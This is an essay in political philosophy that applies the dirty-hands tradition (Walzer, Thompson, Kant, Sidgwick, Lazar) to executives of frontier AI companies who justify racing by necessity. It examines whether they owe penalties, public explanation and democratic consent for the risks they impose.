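# Publicity and accountability for AI leaders who justify racing by necessity

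## What does the dirty-hands tradition ask of a leader who does wrong out of necessity?

Some heads of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, say the systems they are building could do catastrophic harm. They also say they have to build them, because somebody worse or less careful would otherwise get there first. Racing here means developing AI faster than one thinks safe, or faster than one would without rivals.

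Political philosophers say a leader has "dirty hands" when they do the best thing available and still commit a moral wrong by doing it. The idea goes back at least to Machiavelli, but the present debate began when the political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, borrowed the phrase from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In the play, a Communist leader, filthy "right up to the elbows", asks whether anyone can govern innocently, and Walzer answered no. Most of the writing since then concerns politicians and soldiers. It bears on AI because it separates two questions that people tend to treat as one: whether an act was justified, and what the person who did it owes afterwards.

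### The candidate and the prisoner

Walzer's first case is a small one, about a decent man running in an election that we are to assume ought to be won. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who controls votes and wants school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate puts off his aides and refuses even to work out how the deal would affect the campaign. He may have good reasons. Some supporters may back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals. He may suspect that his own career, more than the cause, makes the deal tempting, or he may just think it dishonest. Walzer claims that if the election matters enough, we hope he will overcome his scruples, and that we would still rather have him make the deal than someone who never had scruples.

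In the second case, a politician wins office on a promise to end a long colonial war that he has always opposed. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate and finds it in the middle of a terrorist campaign. He must first decide whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city, set to go off within twenty-four hours. He orders the torture, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so angrily when he was running for office.

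Walzer thinks it is not enough for a politician who does wrong out of necessity to feel terrible. He contrasts him with Augustine's soldier, who is melancholy about killing even in a just war but is not guilty, because Augustine did not think such killing was wrong. The politician has done wrong, and Walzer writes of him, "Now he is a guilty man." Walzer thinks the politician's willingness to admit his guilt and carry it is the only evidence he can give us that he is both hard enough and good enough for the job.

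Both men chose their positions. Walzer thinks that people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, and these two gave up that right. The second man bears no responsibility for the war that produced his dilemma.

### Being guilty and feeling guilty

Christina Nick and Stephen de Wijze (2023) report in *50 Years of Dirty Hands* that most of Walzer's analytic colleagues dismissed his central claim as self-contradictory, and that, by Walzer's own account, some teachers assigned the article to first-year students as an example of incoherence. The simplest version of the objection is utilitarian. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, and ordering the torture had the best consequences, then the order was right and the leader has nothing to answer for. On this view, he may be upset, and perhaps we should comfort him or honour him for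 making a hard decision.

Walzer considers three versions of the utilitarian view. In the first, each decision stands alone and the agent weighs only the options in front of him. Walzer replies that nobody lives like that, because we share moral rules with other people and expect to have to explain ourselves when we break them. In the second, the rules exist but only summarize what has worked before, so a person who breaks one for good reason might even be proud of it. Walzer replies that people who have broken a serious rule tend to offer both a justification, which denies fault, and an excuse, which admits it. His example is Hamlet's "I must be cruel only to be kind," in which Hamlet claims a good result without denying that he was cruel.

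The third, cleverer version holds that guilt is useful because it makes people slow to break rules that usually serve everyone well, so a good utilitarian should want people to feel it. Walzer objects that the guilt wouldn't last, because someone who came to believe that it was merely useful, and that he had done nothing wrong, would have no reason to keep feeling it.

Walzer illustrates the difference with a firing squad. Some of the rifles commonly hold blanks, so that no member of the squad knows whether he is a killer. If one member thinks the execution is right but recoils from killing, the blanks ease his mind, and Walzer is glad that they do. Suppose another member believes the prisoner is innocent but takes part anyway, for some overriding political reason. If the blanks comfort him too, he can't have been serious about the prisoner's innocence.

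The second man is left with a moral remainder, the guilt or obligation that persists after a justified wrong. This remainder need not be a feeling. Walzer mentions in a note that Robert Nozick described what is left after someone breaks a rule for good reasons as a possible "duty to make reparations". A person can discharge such a duty, and others can check whether they have.

The firing squad example shows what it takes to believe seriously that one is guilty, but not that the belief is true. Kai Nielsen, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, holds that a person facing two evils should pick the lesser, and that feeling guilty afterwards does not make that person guilty. Walzer's replies rely heavily on how people talk and feel, and a determined utilitarian can say that people are mistaken. Absolutists object that some acts are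 forbidden whatever the stakes, so the politician should have refused and kept his hands clean. I don't think Walzer refutes either side. His position is strongest against people who already agree that what they are doing is wrong, or would be if anyone else did it.

Walzer also rejects a utilitarian escape from guilt that will tempt anyone whose gamble succeeds. Maurice Merleau-Ponty suggested that the agent's anguish is really uncertainty about the outcome, so he can stop feeling guilty if things turn out well. Walzer replies that "history has no powers of absolution". The victims might forgive him, but a good result usually has many causes, including luck, and it doesn't change what he did to get there.

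### Success, suffering and punishment

If the guilt is real, what should the guilty leader do about it? Walzer compares three answers.

Machiavelli asks the leader to succeed. The founder of a republic may have to murder his brother, as Romulus did, or lie to the people, as Numa did, but "when the act accuses, the result excuses." Walzer insists that Machiavelli still thinks these acts are bad. Machiavelli offers to teach rulers "how not to be good", which they would not need to learn if good results made the acts good. But he names no penalty for them. His hero wins power and glory, and Machiavelli never tells us what the hero thinks of himself.

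Max Weber's hero takes up politics knowing that it works through violence, does bad in order to do good, gives up his soul for it and suffers from then on. Walzer admires this up to a point, but objects that the sufferer "himself fixes the price he pays," so the only check on a leader's crimes is how much remorse the leader can stand. Nobody else can tell how much he suffers, or whether he suffers at all, and so we suspect him of masochism or hypocrisy, sometimes rightly. When the suffering is private, other people can neither see the penalty nor limit it. Walzer thinks they sometimes need to see it, because a visible penalty confirms that the act was wrong, and sometimes need to limit it, because nobody wants to be ruled by people who have given themselves up for lost.

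Walzer finds the third answer in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about terrorists in tsarist Russia who kill and are then ready to die for it. Their execution completes the act, and they die happy. Walzer doesn't want to copy their extremism, but he takes from the play the more ordinary idea that a leader with dirty hands "commits a determinate crime" and owes a determinate penalty, after which his hands are about as clean as they can be. He likens this to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. But while the state punishes civil disobedience, hardly anyone punishes a leader who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state. Walzer still prefers Camus's answer, because anyone who tries to imagine a fitting penalty has to look closely at the crime. His successors disagree about whether anyone should actually impose such a penalty.

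### The necessity argument for racing

The claim that a developer must race because a worse or less careful actor would otherwise get there first is the necessity argument. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing, but they set out the assumptions behind it fairly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) With one premise added to fit a company that thinks of itself as the careful one, the argument runs:

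1. AI of this power is technically feasible, and soon.
2. Whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough of an economic and military lead to dominate everyone else.
3. It matters enormously who that is. An authoritarian state could use the advantage to make its rule permanent.
4. Others are racing, or will be, whether or not we do.
5. We would build it more safely, or use it better, than they would.
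6. Therefore we must get there first, even at a pace that we would otherwise think too dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly discuss a version of the argument based on national self-interest, in which a country races because losing would be bad for that country. The fifth premise makes the argument a moral one, because it requires that this particular competitor's victory be better for the world and not only for the winner.

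A simple game shows why the reasoning feels inescapable to those inside it. Two rivals get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore earns more points whatever the rival does: 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both race, and each ends up with 2 instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values.

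In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the same sentence he called building it too fast reckless, and the essay is a plea to slow down, so he accepts much of the argument for racing but not the pace it recommends. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more bluntly that month, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

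In Walzer's terms, Bessent's "can't" has the form of an excuse, though it is not literal, while Amodei's sentence is closer to a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry likewise notes that the British government could have refused to take part in the Allied bombing of German cities, Walzer's later example of a necessary wrong. Necessity here means that the reasons for acting outweigh a serious moral rule, and other people can examine those reasons.

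The fourth premise needs the most examination, since the people who assert it can also affect whether it is true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. Eight days after Bessent's remark, Maria Curi and Marc Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks with China. By November, Bessent was describing a plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warning of serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government had agreed to slow down, and President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. Still, if the two governments can agree on an alert system, they can at least discuss the pace of AI development.

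The comparison with Walzer's politician is also weaker here. He had opposed the war and inherited its consequences. A frontier developer takes part in the race, so when it cites the race to justify racing, it is citing circumstances it helped create.

The stakes of racing fit the tradition better. In later work Walzer allowed dirty hands only when the survival of a whole community is in question, a stricter standard that would rule out the deal with the ward boss. Defenders of racing often claim stakes of about that size. But the wrong is different in kind from torture, because it consists of exposing a great many people, without their consent, to the risk of a disaster that may never happen. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI act as its makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone has dirty hands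 in Walzer's sense if they think a risk of this kind is worth running, all things considered, but also think that nobody is entitled to impose it on others.

### Paying a price and answering for the act

In the dirty-hands tradition, Walzer requires a leader who does wrong out of necessity to accept a penalty, and others must have a say in setting it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed a second requirement for democracies, that the leader be able to defend the act before the public.

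The second demand involves both publicity and accountability, which are easy to confuse. Publicity means that a decision and the reasons for it are open to the people it affects. Accountability means that someone must explain a decision to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A chief executive who publishes an honest essay about the dangers of AI provides some publicity, but the essay does not make its author accountable if readers cannot demand an answer or do anything about a bad one. A company can also be accountable without publicity, as when an inspector with enforcement powers questions it in private.

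Secrecy makes both demands harder to meet. Other people can't decide the penalty for an act they don't know about, so a leader who hides the wrong decides alone how much to suffer, like Weber's hero. Nick and de Wijze quote Thompson's phrase "doubly dirty hands" for politicians who conceal such wrongs from the citizens who should judge them. Richard Bellamy disagrees and thinks these politicians should wear "clean gloves" and keep quiet, so that citizens don't lose faith in a democratic project that always falls short of its ideals.

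Many leaders will say that none of this applies to them, because racing is right and wrongs nobody. If they are correct, the first demand lapses, because there is no guilt or moral remainder and a penalty would fall on an innocent person. The second demand doesn't obviously lapse, since people often have to explain decisions they believe were right. A minister who is certain that a policy was correct still has to answer questions about it in parliament.

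A leader who denies any wrong may have more to explain than one who admits it. The leader who admits it can point to what they have sacrificed as a sign that they took the wrong seriously, while the one who denies it can rely only on the calculation. That calculation depends on all five premises, including one about what rivals will do and another about the leader's own superior care, which few people judge well in themselves. A better way to avoid explaining is to argue that a chief executive is not a minister, and that nobody outside the company has the standing to ask.

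## What does democracy add, and does it bind the heads of private companies?

Whether a chief executive may refuse a question that a minister has to answer depends on why the minister has to answer it. In *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987), Dennis Thompson argues that the reason is that officials in a democracy act for citizens and together with them. Earlier writers on dirty hands had mostly taken their examples from princes and revolutionaries, and Thompson thought they had missed what changes when citizens entrust a leader with power. Citizens have not entrusted a company's chief executive with power in this way. That could mean that chief executives owe the public less than ministers do, or that they have no business making the decision to race at all.

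### Acting with consent and without it

De Wijze, in *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* (2014), quotes the dilemma at the core of Thompson's argument. An official who commits a necessary wrong either has the citizens' consent or doesn't.

Suppose Walzer's politician had told voters that he would order torture in an emergency, and they had elected him anyway. The prisoner would suffer just as much, but the voters would share the guilt, so Walzer's account of one man who bears the guilt and is punished for it would no longer fit. In Walzer's own version, the politician had campaigned against torture, so he wrongs both the prisoner and the voters, whose authority he uses for something they never agreed to. Thompson adds that acting without consent casts doubt on whether the decision was justified at all. In a democracy, people judge such decisions by debating them openly, and a leader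 who bypasses citizens damages the conditions for that debate.

*The Ethics of Democratic Deceit* (Edyvane, 2015) retells the philosopher Sissela Bok's example of Lyndon Johnson, who ran for president in 1964 as the candidate of peace although his advisers had told him that a bigger war in Vietnam was inevitable. He won by a landslide, but even someone who thinks the war was necessary can't say that those voters approved it.

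Citizens who consent to a politician's wrongdoing share the guilt, but the politician remains guilty too. De Wijze reports that Martin Hollis thought citizens' hands were as dirty as those of the politician who acted in their name, while David Archard thinks they are less dirty, because the politician chooses the act, is closer to it and can misjudge it. De Wijze agrees with Archard. On both views citizens become parties to the wrong, and Thompson (2018) therefore asks, in the encyclopedia article *Political Ethics*, what they and the state should do to compensate the victims.

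Thompson gives concealment special attention because it stops citizens from judging every other wrong a government commits. He doesn't ban it, but he lists five things to consider in judging a political deception: how important its goal is, whether there were other ways to reach the goal, who the victims are, whether anyone could approve the deception beforehand or discover it later (accountability), and how far it affects what other officials do (containment).

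Edyvane's example of Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, tests the list. If a Soviet nuclear strike had killed the prime minister, Healey would have had to decide whether to strike back. In public he supported nuclear deterrence. Much later he admitted that he would not have given an order that would have killed 20 million Russians. The goal, preventing a nuclear attack, could hardly have been more important, and he had no obvious alternative, since a deterrent doesn't work if the person who controls it says he won't use it. He deceived British citizens as well as the Soviet government. Nobody could have approved the deception in advance without spoiling it, but Healey eventually revealed it himself. It was also fairly well contained, because he hid only his own intention.

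Suppose a frontier developer told the public its models were safer than its own staff believed. The goal might still be important, but the victims would include everyone exposed to the risk, and the effects would be poorly contained because legislators and regulators would be basing policy on false information. The developer would also have an alternative that Healey lacked, which is to admit the danger and keep building, as several companies do.

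### Whether a democracy can have dirty hands

Some theorists think Thompson concedes too much by allowing that democratic leaders can have dirty hands. David Shugarman calls the idea a contradiction in terms, like a "free slave". He treats the deal with the ward boss in Walzer's example as an attack on the election itself, and he adopts Martin Luther King's principle that the means must be as pure as the end. Maureen Ramsay objects on more practical grounds. She doubts that politicians can reliably judge when a lie will do more good than harm, and she thinks the harm of bypassing the democratic process is enough to outweigh whatever the lie achieves.

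*In Defence of Democratic Dirty Hands* (Nick, 2019) replies with the example of Abraham Lincoln, as the film *Lincoln* portrays him. Lincoln gets the amendment abolishing slavery through Congress by deceiving both wings of his own party about peace talks with the South and offering government jobs to Democrats who have lost their seats. Nick asks why anyone should prefer a country with clean procedures and millions of slaves. In another of Nick's cases, an election official in Germany in 1932 could keep the Nazis from power by stuffing ballot boxes.

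The Lincoln case is hard to answer, but the German one gets much of its force from hindsight. The official in 1932 could only have predicted a disaster, and people who stuff ballot boxes usually predict a disaster if the other side wins.

De Wijze bases his argument on emergencies. He writes that democratic governance "is not a suicide pact", and that a leader facing a ruthless enemy may have no time to consult anyone. He also points out that Shugarman accepts dirty hands as defensible in self-defence, or when all other options have failed, which is hard to reconcile with calling the idea a contradiction.

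The third critic, S. L. Sutherland, distrusts leaders who decide alone and in a hurry when to break the rules, and wants institutions to decide in advance which responses are permitted. De Wijze counts her among those who deny that democratic dirty hands are possible. Nick, working from an earlier article of hers, disagrees. On Nick's reading, Sutherland lets leaders skip public deliberation in an emergency as long as it takes place afterwards. If that is right, her view is close to de Wijze's, because he too expects the leader to answer later, before a select committee, in court or at an election. Nick's example is President Carter's secret mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran, which failed and left eight people dead. Within a month the government had ordered an inquiry, and the failure contributed to Carter's defeat in the next election.

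The defenders win the argument about whether a democratic leader can have dirty hands. But de Wijze's case relies on emergencies that leave no time to ask the public, followed by a reckoning, and racing fits neither condition well. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered into agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them with commitments running years ahead. A company that can plan its computing years ahead has time to ask people what risks they will accept. And a reckoning afterwards is worth little if nobody survives the harm.

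### Executives whom nobody elected

De Wijze argues that a democracy requires, at a minimum, that citizens delegate power by voting, that the law applies equally to everyone, and that those who hold power remain accountable to the citizens who gave it to them. The law applies to the head of a company too, but citizens don't appoint chief executives and can't vote them out.

Thompson's 2018 article says, in a parenthesis, that if a leader's decision is not democratically legitimate, we should treat it as an abuse of power and not as a moral dilemma. Read strictly, this would rule out the dirty-hands defence for company leaders. An executive who exposes the public to a catastrophic risk, for the public's own good but without its permission, would be in the position of a vigilante.

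The parenthesis probably doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Thompson is writing there about leaders who act in citizens' name, and he says in the same article that similar problems arise in corporate roles, though less often or less severely. De Wijze finds nothing in the concept of dirty hands that limits it to politics. A private person who breaks down a stranger's door to reach a fire has good reason to do so and isn't abusing power, but still owes the stranger a new door.

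So executives can have dirty hands, but they can't share the guilt with voters. Thompson argues that a minister who acts with democratic consent is not uniquely guilty, because the voters share the guilt. An executive who races without asking anyone shares it with no one, or at least no one outside the company, and so is uniquely guilty in Thompson's sense. Walzer's solitary figure therefore resembles the chief executive more than the minister.

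In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) also leaves a little room for a necessity argument. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. It needs justifying in three respects: what it is for, how it is used, and whether its holders have the right to it. Lazar allows that a good enough end can make up for failures on the last two, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparably valuable, and even then a "moral residue" remains.

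Much of the necessity argument for racing is about the end that racing serves. Its claim that *we* would build the technology more safely than our rivals does address who should have the power, but it appeals to competence, and Lazar denies that competence confers a right to rule. We also have reason to be wary of the claim itself. *The Conduct of Politics* (Wendt 2026) discusses an argument by Uğur Aytaç and Enzo Rossi that, given the incentives of the powerful, we should not take their word that their power is justified. Wendt thinks that an interested source makes a claim suspicious without refuting it, which seems right. A developer's assurance that it is the most careful one in the race is therefore weak evidence, though it may be true.

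### Owing more explanation, not less

If executives can't presume consent, perhaps they owe more disclosure than a minister does. Most of the argument comes from Lazar, who holds that people can't authorise what they don't know about, and can't withdraw an authorisation or challenge a decision if they can't see how the power is being used. So those who govern must be able to explain their decisions to the whole political community, not only to the people affected. The explanation must let a reasonably competent citizen work out whether the powerful are acting within their rights. Showing that a decision was good isn't enough, because that leaves out how they reached it and what entitled them to make it.

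Lazar applies this duty to private companies as well as states, but only where their power *governs*, meaning that it settles and enforces the rules of an institution. A platform that removes people's posts governs them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes such companies as holding public authority in practice without having received it from the public. A company training a large model enforces no rules on anyone, so an executive could fairly say that Lazar's duty doesn't apply to the decision to race.

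Lazar's argument may not strictly cover racing, but the reasons behind it apply. Lazar worries about people who can change the prospects of others who have no comparable power over them, and a developer that takes a risk with everyone's life does that on a larger scale than any content moderator. The developer also can't justify the risk by pointing to its customers' agreement. Lazar gives two reasons why clicking "accept" does little to legitimise a digital platform: users can't agree to burdens that fall on other people, and agreement means little when refusing is not a reasonable option. Both apply more strongly to racing, because people who have never used a chatbot bear the same risk of catastrophe as subscribers and have no way to refuse it.

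William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams before resigning, turned similar concerns into working rules in *Principles for the AGI Race*. Saunders counts a company as racing when it does something that would be bad for others and justifies it by saying the world is better off if it wins. The first rule for such a company is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At the least, people without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision, and Saunders would not count even well-meaning staff who have spent years trying to make the system safe among them.

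Saunders accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary but doesn't accept that the risk of "information leaking to enemies" always justifies it. A company that raises this objection should have a specific threat in mind, based on actual intelligence. It can also ask about hypothetical situations before they become possible. Asking early helps with a problem in Bok's account of political deception. Bok holds that a deceptive practice is legitimate only if people have openly debated it and agreed to it in advance, as with unmarked police cars, and that an official may not simply assume they would agree. Edyvane objects that the more exactly people know what they are agreeing to, the less likely the deception is to work. Racing rarely depends on that sort of surprise. A developer could ask a legislature today what chance of disaster would be too high to justify training a model, without revealing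 to rivals how to build one.

Saunders found that OpenAI fell well short of this standard. The first draft of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it had rated a "Critical" risk. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI added a commitment not to release such a model. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a model was safe enough to release and could overrule the advisory group. The role of anyone outside the company was also unclear.

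Disclosure alone won't supply the missing authority. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, which criticises the constitution that Anthropic writes for its models, Abiri (2026) distinguishes transparency from legitimacy and argues that serious intellectual work gives a company no democratic mandate. An executive who explains everything has still not asked anyone's permission, but the explanation lets other people object and governments step in while there is still time.

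### Encouragement from governments

A company leader might answer that elected officials have already given permission. If an elected government wants its companies to win, as Bessent's refusal to pause implies, those companies are arguably carrying out public policy.

An executive who races openly, with a government's knowledge and approval, has a better claim to act for the public than one who races against its wishes. But encouraging a company is much vaguer than delegating authority to it. Lazar wants an audit trail from each decision, through whoever authorised it, back to the citizens, and uses online copyright to show how authority can be lost along the way. Governments left enforcement to the platforms, which removed more than the law required because they wanted to limit their own liability. In Lazar's view, the platforms were rewriting copyright law without anyone's authority. Similarly,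 a government that urges its companies to beat China has not said what chance of catastrophe they may accept in trying.

Private assurances count for even less. Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick something up, you can't tell the constable from an impostor and have no reason to obey. An executive who says that officials privately approve is likewise asking people to trust a claim they can't check.

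Washington also can't give its encouragement on behalf of people in other countries, who would bear the risk without a vote. Saunders thinks decisions with worldwide risks should ideally involve people outside the United States, and the public directly, as well as governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares companies, national governments and an American-led alliance as possible builders of advanced AI, and suggests that the resulting social changes may be so profound that they require democratic consent.

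Polling gives little support for presuming that consent. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank devoted to keeping the United States ahead in technology, asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

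The question was about government policy, so it doesn't directly measure what people would allow a company to do. Someone could want strict rules and still want an American firm to get there first. A poll also wouldn't authorise anything, even if the results were reversed. But when an executive says that the public would agree to the race if it understood the stakes, that is a prediction, and this result counts against it.

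### Investors and trade secrets

The best case for saying nothing starts from executives' ordinary duties. They manage other people's money and owe loyalty to the company and its owners. Elected legislatures decide what executives must tell everybody else, and can pass another law if they want to know more. Confidentiality also serves the public, since few people would invest billions in research that competitors could copy. And if a careful company discloses more than a careless one, customers and capital may go to the careless one, which is the outcome that the necessity argument warns against. On this view, executives should answer to a board and the courts, because nobody in particular can hold them to account on behalf of "the public" at large.

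Most of this defence holds for most companies, but it is a strange one for someone who has said that the product might kill everyone. An executive who builds AI because it makes money can point to investors as the people owed an explanation, but one who builds it because the world would otherwise be worse off has appealed to everyone's interests. Investors can't accept a risk on behalf of people who own no shares.

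Commercial secrecy also justifies withholding less information than the argument requires. A rival could use a training method or a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, but the name of the person who can stop a training run has no technical use. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers begin by publishing that kind of information: who can say no, who is accountable for saying yes, how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. They admit that the first company to do so may face extra administrative work and some harm to its reputation, but it would not have to reveal its capabilities or slow down.

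Some facts really are sensitive, such as how close a dangerous capability is or how a safeguard fails. Lazar's model for these is military AI, where a country's forces need not explain themselves to the enemy but do owe an explanation, in a secure setting, to the representatives citizens chose to oversee them. A developer could brief a legislative committee on the same terms without revealing its trade secrets to competitors.

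## Must a race decision be defended in public, or is it enough that it could be?

An executive may agree that the public deserves an explanation and still not give one. The executive might say that the company has weighed the matter and that any reasonable person who saw its reasoning would accept it, so it makes no difference whether anyone actually sees it. This reply relies on hypothetical publicity, which requires that one could announce the principle of a decision without defeating it or removing its justification. Actual publicity requires the decision-maker to announce the decision and the reasons for it.

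How far apart the two standards are depends on the principle. A frontier developer might act on any of these:

- "We build faster than we think safe because a rival would otherwise win."
- "We understate the danger so that we are not stopped."
- "We keep security details secret."

### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant proposed the hypothetical standard in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states might stop fighting wars. He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle a person acts on, including what they mean to do, in what circumstances and to what end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that the test applies to the maxim, not to the act or the motive. Police who plan to raid a gang can't announce the date, but they pass the test because they can announce their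 policy of raiding gangs without warning. The inspector in charge doesn't have to disclose that he or she hopes the raid will lead to a promotion.

A maxim can fail because announcing it would defeat its purpose, or because announcing it would provoke opposition from everyone, which Kant attributes to the injustice it threatens. Most of his examples are of the first kind. If a large state announced that it wanted to swallow a small neighbour whose land cuts its territory in two, the small states would unite against it. If a state was known to think it may break a treaty whenever its survival is at stake, nobody would sign a treaty with it. If a state feared a neighbour's growing strength and announced that it meant to strike first, Kant thinks it would only bring on the neighbour's attack sooner.

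Kant calls his publicity test "only negative" because it can show that a maxim is unjust but not that it is just. His own example of rebellion shows why. The maxim of rebellion fails, he argues, because a people that reserved the right to overthrow its ruler could never found a state, since the ruler would not really be in charge. The ruler's maxim passes, because he can openly promise to execute the leaders of any revolt and nobody is strong enough to make him regret saying it. Yet Kant grants that a tyrant violates the people's rights and suffers no injustice when they depose him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more maxims he can safely publish. Kant more or less concedes this about states when he says that a decidedly superior power doesn't need to hide its plans. Likewise, a developer that announces it is taking a serious risk with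 everyone's lives, and then carries on, has shown that nobody could stop it, but not that it was entitled to take the risk.

The test also depends heavily on how the maxim is worded. The police raid fails if its maxim includes the date, though nothing about the raid is unjust, and almost anything passes if its maxim is vague enough. In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), the legal philosopher David Luban imagines courts whose real purpose is to keep the peace, but whose rulings people accept only because they think the purpose is justice. The maxim "Let people think, wrongly, that we are pursuing justice" fails the test, but the more general "Let people mistake one legitimate goal for another when that serves the first" probably passes, and it permits the same deception. Kant gives no rule for choosing between the two versions.

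As a repair, Luban suggests counting a maxim's self-defeat against it only if whatever defeats it has some moral justification of its own. Small states that unite against an invader have such a justification, unlike gangsters who flee a raid.

### Acts that are right only in secret

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that an act could fail Kant's test and still be right, and even that secrecy could be what made it right. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) argues for this by comparing lying with celibacy. If everyone lied, or everyone stayed celibate, the results would be terrible, so a utilitarian can allow either one only as an exception. A utilitarian can allow celibacy openly, because most people will want to marry anyway. But people refrain from lying largely because they believe it is wrong, and that belief would fade if everyone heard that they might lie when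 they liked. So if a particular lie would do more good than harm, the person who tells it should not publicize the exception.

Henry Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do "in the face of the world". He adds that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret", even though he published it.

Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In such a society, a few people know the real reasons for the rules, and everyone else obeys without knowing them. The objection is to that relationship, and it would hold even if the few calculated correctly, because they would still be managing other people instead of reasoning with them.

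De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick against Williams and treat Sidgwick's conclusion as following from judging acts by their consequences. Brad Hooker's reply to them, *Publicity in morality*, explains why it follows. On this view, blaming someone and recommending something are also acts, so their consequences decide whether they are right. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints an earlier passage in which Peter Singer puts the idea to a milder use that few people would find sinister. He says that if a very demanding morality would put people off helping the poor, one should advocate a less demanding one.

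A developer could use Sidgwick to build a respectable-looking argument for skipping a safety test in secret. It would say that its staff are unusually good, so it can skip the test without much danger, but that other companies, which are not as good, would skip theirs if they knew.

But Sidgwick himself gave most of the reasons to distrust this. He thought that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough that a hidden exception would do no harm. Disapproval can't restrain conduct that nobody knows about, and concealing things makes a person less truthful. He also found that professions that exempt their members from an ordinary moral rule had usually relaxed it "rather for the convenience of individuals" than for the good of the community. An executive whose fortune depends on the next model is open to the same suspicion.

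### Why a real chance of disclosure matters

Anyone who applies Kant's test in private has to imagine the audience. Kant meant an ideal and rational public, but an executive can easily picture one that shares the company's estimate of its rivals and its faith in its own engineers. Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that the best way to get officials to form policies that could withstand publicity is to raise the odds that the policies will have to. He keeps the hypothetical standard and uses actual publicity to enforce it. Someone who expects to read a memo aloud to a hostile committee has to think about the committee's questions while writing it.

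The same encyclopedia entry notes that civil servants who know citizens can request their documents may behave better, but may also move awkward discussions from paper into conversation. Privacy can also improve discussion. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) cites studies of the European Council of Ministers and the Swiss parliament to support the view that people argue more frankly and compromise more easily in private.

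This is a good argument against making every draft and meeting public, but a weaker one against publishing decisions and the reasons for them. A company could let its researchers argue in private about whether to train a model, then announce what it decided, what the main objections were and who overruled them.

Luban also distinguishes three degrees of publicity: everyone can find something out, everyone also knows that the others know it, or people actively argue about it. An essay on a company's website achieves the first and perhaps the second. According to the encyclopedia entry, Kant probably did not have real debate in mind, since the result would depend on who happened to take part. But debate matters most for Luban's purpose, because a leader has less to fear from readers than from people who can challenge the weakest premise.

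### Approving the rules for secrecy

Some secrets are worth keeping, and officials who had to disclose them would have to abandon the policies that depend on them. Citizens need to know what their government is doing in order to judge it, but some policies they might well approve, such as undercover policing or devaluing a currency, would fail if the government revealed them. Thompson called this a dilemma of accountability in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999).

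Thompson's solution is second-order publicity, in which the public debates and approves the rules for keeping secrets without learning the secrets. Officials admit that they are withholding something and say why, so citizens can judge whether that kind of reason is good enough. American agencies sometimes respond to records requests by refusing to confirm or deny that the records exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this practice need not conflict with Kant's test, as long as the public has discussed the permitted grounds and somebody checks how the agency uses them. Sidgwick's proposal would not qualify, because he wanted to hide the rule as well as the act.

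The surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed shows what goes wrong without such a debate. Mokrosinska points out that it rested on assumptions about how great the danger was and how much privacy people would give up to reduce it. Reasonable citizens disagree about both, and the secrecy kept them from arguing about either. The National Security Agency could have put those questions to the public without naming any targets. A developer who decides how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting is making the same kind of judgement, which engineering knowledge cannot settle.

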